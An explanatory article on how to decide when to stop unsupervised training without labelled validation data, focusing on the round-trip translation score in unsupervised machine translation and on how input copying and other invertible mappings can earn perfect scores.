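# Deciding when to stop unsupervised training without labelled validation data

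## Why training without labels has no obvious stopping point

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training when a monitored score stops improving, or going back to an earlier saved version that scored better. The score normally comes from validation data, which developers keep out of training and use to choose settings or decide when to stop. Validation examples usually have labels, the correct answers that a program compares with the model's outputs. For some tasks, nobody has the correct answers. For example, two languages may each have a large written literature but almost no translations between them, or a laboratory may have thousands of microscope images in which no expert has outlined the cells. Developers can still train a model on such material, but they have to base the decision to stop on a score computed from unlabelled data. A model can sometimes score very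 well on such a measure while producing useless output.

### How labelled data ends a training run

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes in small steps. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that falls as the outputs get closer to the training targets. It then shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and a copy of the model saved at one point in training is called a checkpoint. A training run produces a series of models, and someone has to choose which one to use.

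The training loss is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep, because a large network can go on lowering it by memorising the examples. So developers compute a second score on labelled validation data, typically after every epoch. The usual stopping rule has a single setting, the patience. With a patience of 20, training ends after 20 epochs in a row without a new best score, and developers keep the best-scoring checkpoint. For example, if validation accuracy peaks at epoch 63, they stop training at epoch 83 and keep the model from epoch 63.

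Under this rule, the validation score is used both to rank the checkpoints and to determine how many there are to rank. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested these two uses separately on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. They trained every classifier for the full planned number of epochs, then worked out which checkpoint each validation score would have chosen with and without early stopping. No score was best throughout. When all checkpoints were available, ranking them by the final evaluation measure, such as accuracy, often worked as well as ranking them by a loss, or better. With a patience of 20, the same choice could give worse results, so even with fully labelled validation data, a score that ranks checkpoints well can be a poor basis for stopping. A likely reason is that accuracy changes in jumps and can stay flat for 20 epochs before improving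 again.

### What goes missing with the labels

Developers without labels can still set aside French sentences that the model never sees in training and check that it handles them as well as the training sentences, which guards against memorisation. But they cannot compare the outputs with correct answers. The training loss of an unsupervised method measures something more indirect, such as how well the model restores missing words in a sentence, or how well its predictions for an image agree with its predictions for a distorted copy. That loss can keep falling, even on held-out data, while the quality the developers want stops improving or gets worse.

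Reith, Franzen and colleagues (2025) recorded a case of this kind in *SelfAdapt*. They took Cellpose, a widely used program for outlining individual cells in microscope images, and trained it further on unlabelled images of a new type, using its own averaged predictions as targets. For one run, they compared several candidate stopping scores with performance on a labelled test set. The model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the presence of a cell, rose throughout the run. A patience rule based on confidence would therefore never have stopped the run, even though the true performance had peaked and started to fall.

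Confidence was a proxy metric here, a computable score used in place of the quality we want. Raising a proxy metric without raising that quality is called gaming. The term doesn't imply intent, since an optimiser keeps whatever parameter changes improve the score. The extreme result of gaming is a degenerate solution, a useless output that gives the objective its best or nearly best value.

### Learning to translate from two unconnected piles of text

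Unsupervised translation has an unusually simple degenerate solution. Ordinary translation systems train on parallel data, in which each sentence is labelled with its translation. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) trained a system without such pairs. They took about 30 million English-French sentence pairs and kept only the English side of one half and only the French side of the other, which left text in each language with no matching translations. Their validation sentences did not match across the languages either.

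Training begins with a crude word-by-word translator, whose dictionary also comes from monolingual text. After that, it relies mainly on back-translation. The current model translates a real French sentence x into an English sentence y, which is probably faulty. The program then trains the English-to-French direction to produce x from y. The loss is −log p(x | y), which is small when the model assigns the original sentence a high probability. The same procedure, run on the English text, trains the other direction, and as each direction improves, it produces better inputs for training the other.

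In back-translation, the real sentence is always the target, so the model's mistakes appear only in the input. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested how much this matters by comparing back-translation with self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own translations as targets. After three cycles of self-distillation from English into Odia, a language of eastern India, 99% of a three-billion-parameter language model's outputs contained no Odia script. Back-translation on the same text, with 1,000 parallel pairs mixed in, improved the translations.

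However, real targets do not force the middle sentence to be a translation. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, call the task "ill-posed" because there are many ways to match the sentences of one language with those of another. The simplest wrong way is input copying, in which the model returns all or part of its input as the translation. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, show why training can get stuck there. If the model answers a French sentence with the same French sentence, then y equals x, and back-translation trains the model to produce x from x. Copying is the best possible answer, so the next round changes nothing and the loss can stay close to zero. They ran into this with a small language model that could barely translate between English and Polish.

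### One sentence, scored two ways

With parallel validation data, copying is easy to catch. The standard score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text, usually a human translation. One test sentence in Lample and colleagues' 2017 paper is the French "une photo d' une rue bondée en ville ." The human reference is "a view of a crowded city street ." and after two rounds of training their system produced "a picture of a crowded city street ."

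Counting the full stop as a word, the output has eight words, and seven of them occur in the reference. Of its seven two-word sequences the reference contains five, of its six three-word sequences four, and of its five four-word sequences three. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root:

100 × (7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) = 100 × (0.25)^(1/4) = 70.7

A further factor lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. Here both have eight words and the factor is 1.

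BLEU is itself a proxy, and a rough one on single sentences. After a third round the system wrote "a picture of a crowded street in a city ." This is, if anything, closer to the French, but it scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Researchers therefore pool the counts of matching sequences over a whole test set. Newer scores, which are computed by a neural network, also miss some errors. XCOMET-XXL, for example, does not check whether the output is in the right language. It gave the Odia translations without Odia script between 29.6 and 42.3 points, while the same model's translations before any training got about 20. Bathla and colleagues discarded the higher values as invalid.

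Despite its faults, BLEU gives a copied French sentence a score of 0 against an English reference, because the two share only a full stop.

Without reference translations, there is nothing to compare the system's English output with. The round-trip score instead measures how closely a text matches the original after the system has translated it into the other language and back. This requires only monolingual text, because the original sentence serves as the reference. Lample and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for French translated through English and English translated through French, then averaged the two.

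Suppose the English "a picture of a crowded city street ." comes back as "une image d' une rue bondée en ville ." This is good French and differs from the original only in using "image" instead of "photo". The matching fractions are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and BLEU is 75.1. A system that copies its input returns the French sentence unchanged after both passes, so every fraction is 1 and BLEU is 100.

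| System | Text after the first leg | BLEU against the English reference | Round-trip score from French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates | a picture of a crowded city street . | 70.7 | 75.1 |
| Copies its input | une photo d' une rue bondée en ville . | 0 | 100 |

The worthless copying system scores 25 points higher than the competent one, which lost points for a harmless choice between two synonyms. This makes the round-trip score unsafe to use in a patience rule. If the model starts copying at some epoch, the score jumps to 100 and no later checkpoint can beat it, so training stops when the patience runs out and the rule selects the copying model.

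A round trip can also score perfectly when the intermediate text is a bad translation rather than a copy of the input. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put the idiom "tit for tat" through a free online translator and got the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", which the same system translated back to "tit for tat". A good translation can also score badly. An English sentence about a home page came back from Italian as gibberish, although the Italian was quite acceptable, because the errors arose in the translation back into English.

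Still, the round-trip score does detect one important kind of failure. Aharon and colleagues also saw models whose output was nearly the same whatever the input. Such output carries no information about the original, so translating it back can't recover the original and the score is low. A high score shows that the output preserved the information in the original, but many mappings other than translation also do this.

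### Three uses of a proxy

How much damage a flaw of this sort does depends on what the developers use the proxy for.

The mildest use of a proxy is to decide when to stop a single run. The proxy only picks from a limited series of checkpoints produced by training on a separate objective, so it only needs to peak at about the time that quality does. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an example from astronomy. A network sorts telescope detections into real and bogus, but the survey wrongly labels some real events "bogus", so accuracy on those labels is a doubtful guide. The developers instead monitor how many of the injected detections, whose labels are the most trustworthy available, the network rejects as bogus, as a share of the total. A network that accepted everything would score perfectly on this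 measure. The rule can still work because the developers train the network on the ordinary loss, which penalises indiscriminate acceptance, and use the proxy only to choose a checkpoint.

Developers also use proxies to choose between runs with different settings, but proxies are more likely to mislead them here. Checkpoints of one run tend to share their faults, whereas a change of settings can change how prone a model is to the fault that the proxy misses. The 2017 translation system dropped and shuffled words in its inputs during training. When Lample and colleagues turned this noise off, the model largely learned to copy, and BLEU from English to French after the first round fell from 27.5 to 16.8. A developer who compared the two settings by round-trip score could well choose the worse one. Lample and colleagues used the score both to choose settings and to decide when to stop, and found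 it less dependable for choosing settings.

*Changing Modalities* (2026) likewise uses one proxy for both purposes. It adapts an image model from one satellite sensor to another, using unlabelled images from both. The score is based on how often the new model's top prediction matches that of the original model, which was trained with labels for its own sensor. Agreement tracked true performance reasonably well in the paper's tests, but a new model that reproduced every error of the original would agree with it perfectly.

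Choosing between stopping rules can also easily depend on labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) ranks 16 rules for stopping a classifier that trains on partly wrong labels. None of the rules needs clean labels or held-out data, but the ranking used clean labels, and the paper concedes that this may have favoured the winning rule. A practitioner without clean labels could apply that rule but could not have repeated the search that found it.

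Using the score as the training objective tests it most severely. Each step moves the parameters towards a higher score, so if a series of small improvements leads to a degenerate solution, training can follow it there rather than reaching that solution only by accident. Attia and Fikri (2026) use the round trip this way in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. Their model translates an English sentence into a language such as Wolof and back, and is rewarded according to how closely the returned English resembles the original. They recognised that the intermediate translation might be nonsense, and checked its fluency separately.

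Back-translation nearly fits this third use. Its loss also measures how well the model recovers an original sentence, but the program holds the first leg fixed while it trains the second, so nothing directly pushes the first leg towards text that is easy to decode. Copying the input is still a stable end point, and it also earns a perfect round-trip score. The round-trip score is therefore a weak check on back-translation, because both the score and the loss can be at their best when the model translates nothing.

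## The round-trip score as a stopping rule for unsupervised translation

Lample and colleagues proposed the round-trip score in 2017 as a substitute for BLEU against reference translations, and measured how well the two agreed. Later work reused their rule and tested round trips on finished translation systems. The results vary widely, mostly because some studies compared checkpoints of one run, while others compared runs with different settings, competing systems, or one system's performance in many languages.

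### The procedure at each checkpoint

Let FE(x) be the model's English translation of a French sentence x, and EF(y) its French translation of an English sentence y. The score of a checkpoint is

½ · average of BLEU(x, EF(FE(x))) over French x + ½ · average of BLEU(y, FE(EF(y))) over English y

For their large English-French experiment, Lample and colleagues drew 3,000 unpaired English and French validation sentences from their monolingual text. For Multi30k, a smaller collection of image captions, they used 500 sentences in each language. At each checkpoint, the current model translates every validation sentence into the other language and back, and developers keep the checkpoint with the highest average round-trip score.

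Using both halves matters because the program checks only the text at the end of a trip. When a trip starts from French, the program never compares the English produced in the middle with real English. The trip that starts from English partly makes up for this, since the program checks the English at the end.

*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Weight Sharing* (2018) used the round-trip score in a patience rule that ended training after ten evaluations without an improvement. Its developers also drew 3,000 validation sentences from monolingual text.

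The 2017 system starts from a bilingual dictionary produced by a method that has its own label-free stopping rule. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and learns to map the vectors of one language onto those of the other. To score a mapping, the program finds a translation for each of the 10,000 most frequent source words and averages the similarity between each word's vector and its translation's. The developers used this average both to stop training and to choose settings, and it followed the true accuracy closely in the run they plotted. But it has a similar weakness, because a mapping that placed every word next to a wrong translation would also score high.

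### How closely the score followed real quality

English, French and German have plenty of reference translations, so Lample and colleagues could check their rule against test BLEU. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.95 when they used the score to decide when to stop a run, and 0.75 when they used it to choose between settings. The models they chose by round-trip score were sometimes 1 or 2 BLEU worse than those they chose with 500 parallel sentences. That is a substantial loss for this system, because a third round of training on the image captions raised BLEU from English to French by only about one point, from 31.72 to 32.76.

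Even a correlation of 0.95 does not guarantee a good stopping point. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, and true quality peaks at the eighth while the round-trip score keeps rising to the end. The table ranks the checkpoints by each measure, with 10 the best.

| Checkpoint | 1 to 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by round-trip score | 1 to 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by true quality | 1 to 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

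Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks and n is the number of checkpoints. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/990 = 0.95. But a patience rule would never have stopped this run, and would have kept the third-best checkpoint. Whether that matters depends on how steeply quality falls after the peak, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. The example is invented, and the two scores moved closely together in the run that Lample and colleagues plotted. Still, the example shows that most of a high correlation can come from the early part of a run, where there is little doubt about which checkpoint is better.

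This is also one reason choosing between settings is harder. Within a run, training raises both scores. An early checkpoint garbles sentences in both directions and scores low on both measures, and most later ones do better. Finished runs with different settings share no such trend, and their true scores may be close.

A change of settings can also make a model more likely to do things that raise the round-trip score without improving translation, such as copying its input or translating very literally. A developer can't tell from a higher score alone whether the translations are better. Trying more settings makes this worse, because the top-scoring model is then more likely to be one whose score overstates its quality.

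### The training loss makes almost the same trip

Back-translation already trains the model to recover original sentences, so one may wonder what the round-trip score adds. In the notation used above, the back-translation loss in the 2018 follow-up by Lample and colleagues is

average of −log P(x | FE(x)) over French x + average of −log P(y | EF(y)) over English y

Like the score, it covers a trip in each direction. The two measurements differ in three ways, however.

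For the loss, the model predicts each word of x given the correct earlier words. For the round-trip score, it generates the whole sentence from its own earlier words, so an early mistake can cause errors later in the sentence. The two calculations may also use different intermediate translations. In the 2017 system, the loss uses translations from the previous round's model, with some words dropped and shuffled, whereas the score uses the current model to translate in both directions.

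The most important difference is that the program holds the first leg fixed when it trains on the loss. The optimiser uses the gradient to decide which way to move each parameter. But FE(x) is a string of words, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it the same and occasionally changes it to a different string, so the first leg provides no useful gradient.

In 2016, He and colleagues optimised essentially the same round-trip score directly, using reinforcement learning to pass the training signal through the first translation. Lample and colleagues considered this inefficient, and in the 2018 paper they also reported no improvement from passing gradients through the first translation.

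Holding the outward leg fixed removes the direct incentive to hide information in the middle sentence, which probably helps explain why the score worked as well as it did. But the two directions share parameters, so each step that improves the return leg also changes the outward leg. The score is a weak check on back-translation, but it can still reveal memorisation or an unstable run.

### Transformers, LSTMs and a hundred labelled sentences

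The 2018 paper tested the rule on two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer relates every word directly to all the others. Lample and colleagues found that the round-trip score correlated highly with test BLEU for Transformers, but not always for LSTMs, so they chose their best LSTM models with 100 parallel sentences instead.

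This is surprising, because the system behind the 0.95 correlation was itself an LSTM. The 2018 version kept that architecture but split words into smaller units, started from a different initialisation and used a simpler loss. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on one system will hold for its successor, and needs reference translations to check it again.

Very small labelled sets also have problems. The 2018 paper also presents a phrase-based system, an older type of translator that looks up possible translations of short phrases and combines them. The system uses the Moses toolkit, which has 15 settings, such as the penalty for each extra word. The table gives test BLEU from English to French for three ways of choosing these settings.

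| How the settings were chosen | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| Tuned on 100 parallel sentences | 26.42 |
| Toolkit defaults, no tuning | 27.09 |
| Tuned on 3,000 parallel sentences | 28.02 |

Tuning on 100 sentences overfitted them and did worse than no tuning, while tuning on 3,000 gained nearly a point over the defaults. The same paper used 100 sentences to choose its LSTMs, but the risk of overfitting was much lower there because the search picked one of a few dozen checkpoints rather than adjusting 15 numbers together. A hundred labelled sentences may therefore be enough to catch a checkpoint that copies its input, but too few to separate two good settings.

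Choosing the number of back-translation rounds is also a stopping decision. In the phrase-based system, English-to-German BLEU reached 17.94 after the third round and fell to 17.77 after the fourth. The paper's main comparison lists 17.9, the third-round score. The drop is tiny, but a developer without reference translations would not have seen it.

### Round trips through finished systems

Before unsupervised translation, people who could not read the target language used round trips to judge online translators. Somers tested this practice in 2005 by putting four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online systems and back, which gave 20 pairs of scores. The correlation between BLEU for the outward translation and BLEU for the round trip was −0.04. With the F-score, another measure of word overlap, the correlation was 0.61, which he considered far too low to be useful. For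 two of the texts, the system with the best outward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

In a second experiment, Somers tested whether round-trip translation could show which texts are easy to translate. He compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, with three hard ones. The correlations were −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score, but six texts are too few to distinguish either from zero.

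Somers thought the cause was that these systems translated word for word when they could not analyse a sentence. Replacing each word with its most common equivalent and then translating back the same way restores most of the original words, even if the intermediate translation is bad. He wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings because BLEU and the F-score, the metrics he had used, reward matching words even in a sentence that makes no sense.

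*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) compared round-trip BLEU with human scores for systems from a 2019 translation competition. There were between 11 and 22 systems for each language pair and direction, and Google Translate produced every return translation. The average correlation was 0.60 for translation into English and 0.22 for translation out of English. Correlations for individual language directions ranged from −0.63 for English to Czech to 0.93 for English to Kazakh. Ordinary BLEU, which uses reference translations, had an average correlation with the human scores of about 0.9 in both groups.

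They also varied the return system. For 22 English-German systems, they used several checkpoints of one German-English model for the trip back:

| Training steps of the return model | BLEU of the return model | Correlation of round-trip BLEU with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31.30 | 0.51 |
| 20,000 | 34.75 | 0.62 |
| 40,000 | 36.38 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 38.96 | 0.74 |

A half-trained return model makes the round-trip score a poor guide to when to stop training. In an unsupervised run, the model being judged also translates the output back, so the way the score measures quality changes from one checkpoint to the next. The score can rise because the return translation has improved while the outward translation has stayed the same.

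BLEU is part of the problem. One English sentence in Moon and colleagues' data, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." The meaning hadn't changed, but the sentence ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 by round-trip BLEU. When they replaced BLEU with a neural measure of similarity in meaning, the correlation for English-German was between 0.91 and 0.95 with every return system they tried. Such a measure doesn't penalize harmless paraphrases, but a copied sentence still gets a perfect score.

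Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the most favourable verdict on round trips in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*. They attribute the older negative results to copying. Phrase-based statistical systems usually copy unknown words unchanged. An untranslated "Biotech" in a German sentence is an error, but it returns to English intact. A system that correctly writes "Biotechnologie" may get back "Biotechnology" instead of "Biotech" and lose points.

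To test this, Zhuo and colleagues trained five versions of a phrase-based system that differed in one threshold, which controls how many phrases the system stores. They ran each version twice, once copying unknown words and once deleting them, for six combinations of language pair and direction. The correlation between round-trip BLEU and reference BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and between 0.99 and 1.00 with deletion.

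The experiment shows convincingly that copying can invert the score, so that worse systems score higher. It gives weaker evidence that round trips rank systems well once copying is gone. These figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line. The paper also gives Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of systems the two scores put in the same order. A developer choosing the best checkpoint needs that order to be right. For German to English without copying, Pearson's correlation was 1.00 but Kendall's was only 0.20, probably because one or two very poor systems produced the high Pearson correlation while the order of the others was close to random.

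Copying can't explain everything, either. For English to Czech, Moon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 among 12 older systems from a 2012 competition and −0.63 among 11 neural ones. If copying by statistical systems were the whole problem, the correlation should have been higher among the neural systems.

For neural translation, Zhuo and colleagues scored single multilingual models on 380 combinations of source and target language. For one of them, mBART50, the BLEU of translations from language A into language B correlated at 0.78 with the round-trip BLEU starting from A, and at 0.94 with the round-trip BLEU starting from B. They attribute the difference to the last leg, because a round trip from B ends with a translation from A into B, the direction being tested. Some of the difference may also arise because both BLEU scores are then computed on text in B, and some languages get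 lower BLEU scores than others. Either explanation supports averaging over both directions, as the stopping rule does.

But these correlations compare languages for a single model. They show that a model's round trips are better in the languages it translates well, which is easier to detect than a small difference between two checkpoints. The same researchers also ranked five existing systems, including Google Translate and mBART50, on the test texts of a 2020 news translation competition. Kendall's correlation averaged 0.48 with round trips from the source language and 0.70 with round trips from the target language. On biomedical texts, the average with round trips from the target language was 0.50. To predict BLEU from round-trip scores, the researchers also had to fit a formula to parallel data from other texts.

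Round trips are best at detecting lost information, because translating back can't restore it. In another test, Zhuo and colleagues made 17 artificial competitors by deleting between 0% and 80% of the words from Google's translations. Round-trip scores ranked all 17 correctly in each of three language pairs.

They also added copying systems to the ranking on news texts. With three systems that translated and two that copied, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true quality was −0.30. They then sent each system's output through every competitor's return leg and averaged the results, which raised the Pearson correlation to 0.98, although Kendall's was 0.55. The developer of an unsupervised system could do something similar by taking the return leg from a separate training run, but this would help little if both runs had learned to copy.

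Round trips are now used to evaluate large language models too. *M-GATE* (2026) ranks models in 29 languages by having each model translate 100 English sentences out and back. The model translates back in a separate request, so it can't see the original, and another model judges whether the result kept the original meaning. The benchmark's developers chose this design because human raters could not keep up with a constantly changing leaderboard. They acknowledge that the score mixes the quality of the outward and return translations. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) applies the same technique to leading multilingual models.

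### Labels in work that calls itself unsupervised

Because the round-trip score can fail, researchers may keep a small parallel set for validation and still call the system unsupervised. The 2018 paper by Lample and colleagues lists its LSTM results in a table of "fully unsupervised results", although they selected the models with 100 parallel sentences. Their phrase-based system for Urdu to English scored 12.3 BLEU, compared with 9.8 for a supervised system trained on 800,000 noisy sentence pairs, but they had tuned its settings on 1,800 parallel sentences. The paper discloses both uses of parallel data, but a reader who looks only at the tables would miss them.

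*Translating away Translationese without Parallel Data* (2023), a paper on making translated text read more like original writing, reviews how earlier projects chose their models. It lists four studies from 2018 to 2022 that trained with little or no parallel data but tuned on parallel validation sets from the same kind of text. Another study doesn't report its validation method. Others borrowed a validation set from a different language pair, or used none and risked a worse model. These examples show that using parallel validation data is common, but they aren't a systematic count and can't be used to estimate how many studies do it.

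A few other rules also need no labels. *Extract and Edit* (2019) chooses settings by the average ranking score its own method assigns to the model's translations. This avoids the round trip but still relies on a score from inside the system.

Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, stopped each unsupervised run when validation BLEU had not improved for ten checkpoints. They don't explain how they computed BLEU, but the term normally means a comparison with reference translations, so they probably used parallel data. Even so, translation between English and the distant languages Chinese, Kazakh and Gujarati scored below 3 BLEU in both directions. A better stopping rule would not have helped, because no checkpoint was good. Lample and colleagues measured their correlations on English, French and German, where training succeeds, and the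 round-trip score may behave differently in runs that never learn to translate.

The practice continues with language models. Aharon and colleagues (2026) trained ten models for each main language pair, had groups of them produce shared training translations, and then picked one model "by validation performance". They tracked BLEU on 100 sentences during training, trained until performance stopped improving, and adjusted their settings on a separate English-French dataset. They don't describe a label-free rule for any of these choices. Bathla and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,000 parallel pairs into the training and said so.

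Aharon and colleagues' results show how much the choice of final model can affect translation quality. They used chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the character sequences it shares with a reference. Before the shared training, the best of their ten Polish-English models scored 22.35 and the average was 20.03, a gap of 2.32 points. By comparison, the method they were testing gained an average of 1.19 points over further training of a single model. After shared training in a group of ten, the best model scored 24.25 and the average was 23.85, a gap of 0.40 points. A developer without references would then lose much less by picking the wrong model, so making the candidates more alike can partly replace a good selection rule.

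In *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning*, Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues (2020) object to the systematic use of parallel data in work described as unsupervised, and recommend label-free criteria for validation. They also doubt that many developers of unsupervised systems have no parallel text, since languages without any seldom have much monolingual text either. In late 2019, Wikipedia existed in only 307 languages, while the parallel collection JW300 covered 343, with an average of around 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. Lample and colleagues chose better settings with 500 sentence pairs than with the round-trip score, and a developer could find that many for most of the languages in JW300, although the text might differ in style from what the system will translate.

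## Translation systems that copied their input

Copying the input gives a perfect round-trip score, as do countless other mappings, so the score can't be used to detect copying. Researchers have therefore tried to prevent copying by changing the training objective or the model, and some have measured how much copying remained.

### Any reversible code scores perfectly

As before, FE translates French into English and EF translates English into French. The round-trip score is perfect when

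EF(FE(x)) = x for every French sentence x, and FE(EF(y)) = y for every English sentence y.

Neither equation refers to meaning. Let c be an invertible code, a rule that turns different sentences into different strings and that a second rule, c⁻¹, can undo. If FE applies c and EF applies c⁻¹, then

EF(FE(x)) = c⁻¹(c(x)) = x,

and the trip from English works in the same way. Copying is the simplest case, with c(x) = x. Spelling every word backwards would also work. Back-translation leaves such a code in place, because every training pair it produces agrees with what the model already does.

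Insisting on real English in the middle doesn't solve the problem. Suppose T is a perfect translator from French to English, and π is a rule that swaps "four" and "eight" wherever they occur in English text. If FE translates and then swaps, while EF swaps back and then translates, the result is

EF(FE(x)) = T⁻¹(π⁻¹(π(T(x)))) = x.

Every intermediate sentence is now fluent English, but those containing either of the two numbers are wrong. Kim and colleagues make the general point in an appendix to their 2020 paper that a model could, in principle, learn any one-to-one matching between the sentences of a corpus and an equally large set of other sentences. For ten sentences on each side, there are 10! = 3,628,800 matchings, and at most a handful give acceptable translations.

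Real translation even does slightly worse than a code, because it loses information. For example, French sentences with "une photo" and "une image" may both become the same English sentence with "a picture". If the two French sentences are equally common, the return model can do no better than giving each a probability of ½, so its average loss is at least −log ½ ≈ 0.69. A code that keeps the two sentences distinct can bring the loss down to 0.

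Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved a more general result for systems that translate between two collections of images. The loss they studied requires a perfect round trip and outputs that, as a whole, have the same distribution as real examples from the target collection. Suppose a pair of mappings meets both requirements, and φ rearranges the inputs without changing their distribution. Then applying φ before the outward mapping and undoing it after the return mapping gives another pair that meets both requirements. They also proved the converse, that any two such pairs differ by exactly one such rearrangement.

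The proof also applies to discrete collections, where a second perfect solution is possible if two items are equally common. In translation, comparing all of a system's English output with real English text would therefore reveal copying, but not a swap of two equally common sentences.

### Why copying is the easiest code to learn

Most neural systems for unsupervised translation use one network for both directions and one vocabulary for both languages, so what the model learns about one language can help with the other. But this also means the model can produce, for example, French words when it should be writing English. *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT* (Liu, Chronopoulou et al., 2023) points out that these errors accumulate, because the model generates each word from the words before it. A first word in the wrong language makes a second one more likely. Developers usually add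 to each word a vector that identifies its language, but this signal is often too weak for distant languages or languages with little text.

The denoising objective also encourages copying. It trains the model to restore a damaged sentence in the same language, and most of the correct output is already in the input. In *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) took mBART, a model that had already learned to restore damaged text in many languages, and trained it on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. After 100 training steps, 89% of its output words were copied from the input, compared with none for a model that started from random parameters. By the end of training, the figures were 10.8% for mBART and 9.3% for the other model. In the human reference translations, 8.5% of words were copies, mostly names. Training on parallel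 data had therefore removed almost all of the excess copying, but an unsupervised system has no correct pairs to learn from, so it may never stop copying too much.

Finally, copying reinforces itself, because each copied back-translation becomes a training pair with two identical sides. Experiments with supervised systems suggest that it takes few such pairs to do damage. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added pairs with the same German sentence on both sides to a clean German-English training set. The table gives the resulting test BLEU for a neural system and a phrase-based one.

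| Copied pairs, as a share of the clean data | Neural system | Phrase-based system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

At 20% copied pairs, the neural system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged, while the phrase-based system never returned more than one sentence unchanged. In the neural runs, BLEU on labelled validation data first rose, then fell as the model overfitted the copied pairs. Reference translations would therefore help a developer stop training before the worst of the decline, but a round-trip score would not.

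A small share of copies matters so much partly because systems search for the single most probable output. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on using pretrained models, explains the arithmetic. Suppose 1% of training pairs are copies, and a sentence has 100 equally good translations. A model that matches the training data exactly gives the copy a probability of 1% and each translation a probability of 0.99%. The copy is then the most probable output, even though the translations together have a probability of 99%.

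Beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs at once, is more likely to find a copy of the input when it considers more candidates. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that BLEU fell by 3.3 with 20 candidates when copied pairs made up 1% of the training data. It also found that 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets were largely copies, sharing at least half their words.

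### A toy task with two perfect solutions

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem to converting between upper and lower case. One "language" consisted of lower-case letters and the other of upper-case letters, with each letter counting as a word. The model was a Transformer with a single layer, and it learned from 100 sentences in each language. It could bring the reconstruction loss to zero in two ways:

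- By converting the case, so that "a b c" becomes "A B C" and then "a b c" again.
- By copying, so that "a b c" stays the same throughout.

In ten runs, the lowercase and uppercase forms of each letter, such as "a" and "A", began with the same vector. In another ten runs, each form began with its own vector.

| Initial vectors for "a" and "A" | Runs that learned to convert case | Runs that reached zero loss |
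|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Separate | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the upper- and lower-case forms of a letter start with equal vectors, the network cannot at first distinguish them in the input. It has to use the marker that specifies the output language to get the case right, and this leads it to the correct solution. Separate vectors make the input's case available from the start, so it is easier to reproduce.

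The loss did not distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. A developer who used it to choose among the 20 finished models would be choosing at random, with a 40% chance of picking one that had failed.

The experiment is tiny, but a gap between 10 and 2 successes is too large to attribute to chance. However, the experiment makes the remedy look easier than it is, because giving "a" and "A" the same vector amounts to supplying a perfect dictionary. Developers of real systems have to infer a dictionary from unrelated text, so their starting vectors match only roughly and the network can still detect the input language.

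### What happens without noise

To discourage copying, Lample and colleagues' 2017 system dropped each input word with a probability of 10%, then shuffled the rest so that no word moved more than three places. It did this to both the sentences in the denoising task and the back-translated inputs. Without noise, they explain, a network quickly learns to copy its input word by word. It would copy a string of random words just as well, so it learns nothing about the language.

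They removed one component at a time and measured BLEU on the Multi30k image captions after the first round of training.

| System | English to French | French to English | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.48 | 28.07 | 23.69 | 19.32 |
| No input noise | 16.76 | 16.85 | 16.85 | 14.61 |
| No denoising objective | 24.32 | 20.02 | 19.10 | 14.74 |
| No adversarial training | 24.12 | 22.74 | 19.87 | 15.13 |
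| Word-by-word dictionary only | 8.54 | 16.77 | 15.72 | 5.39 |

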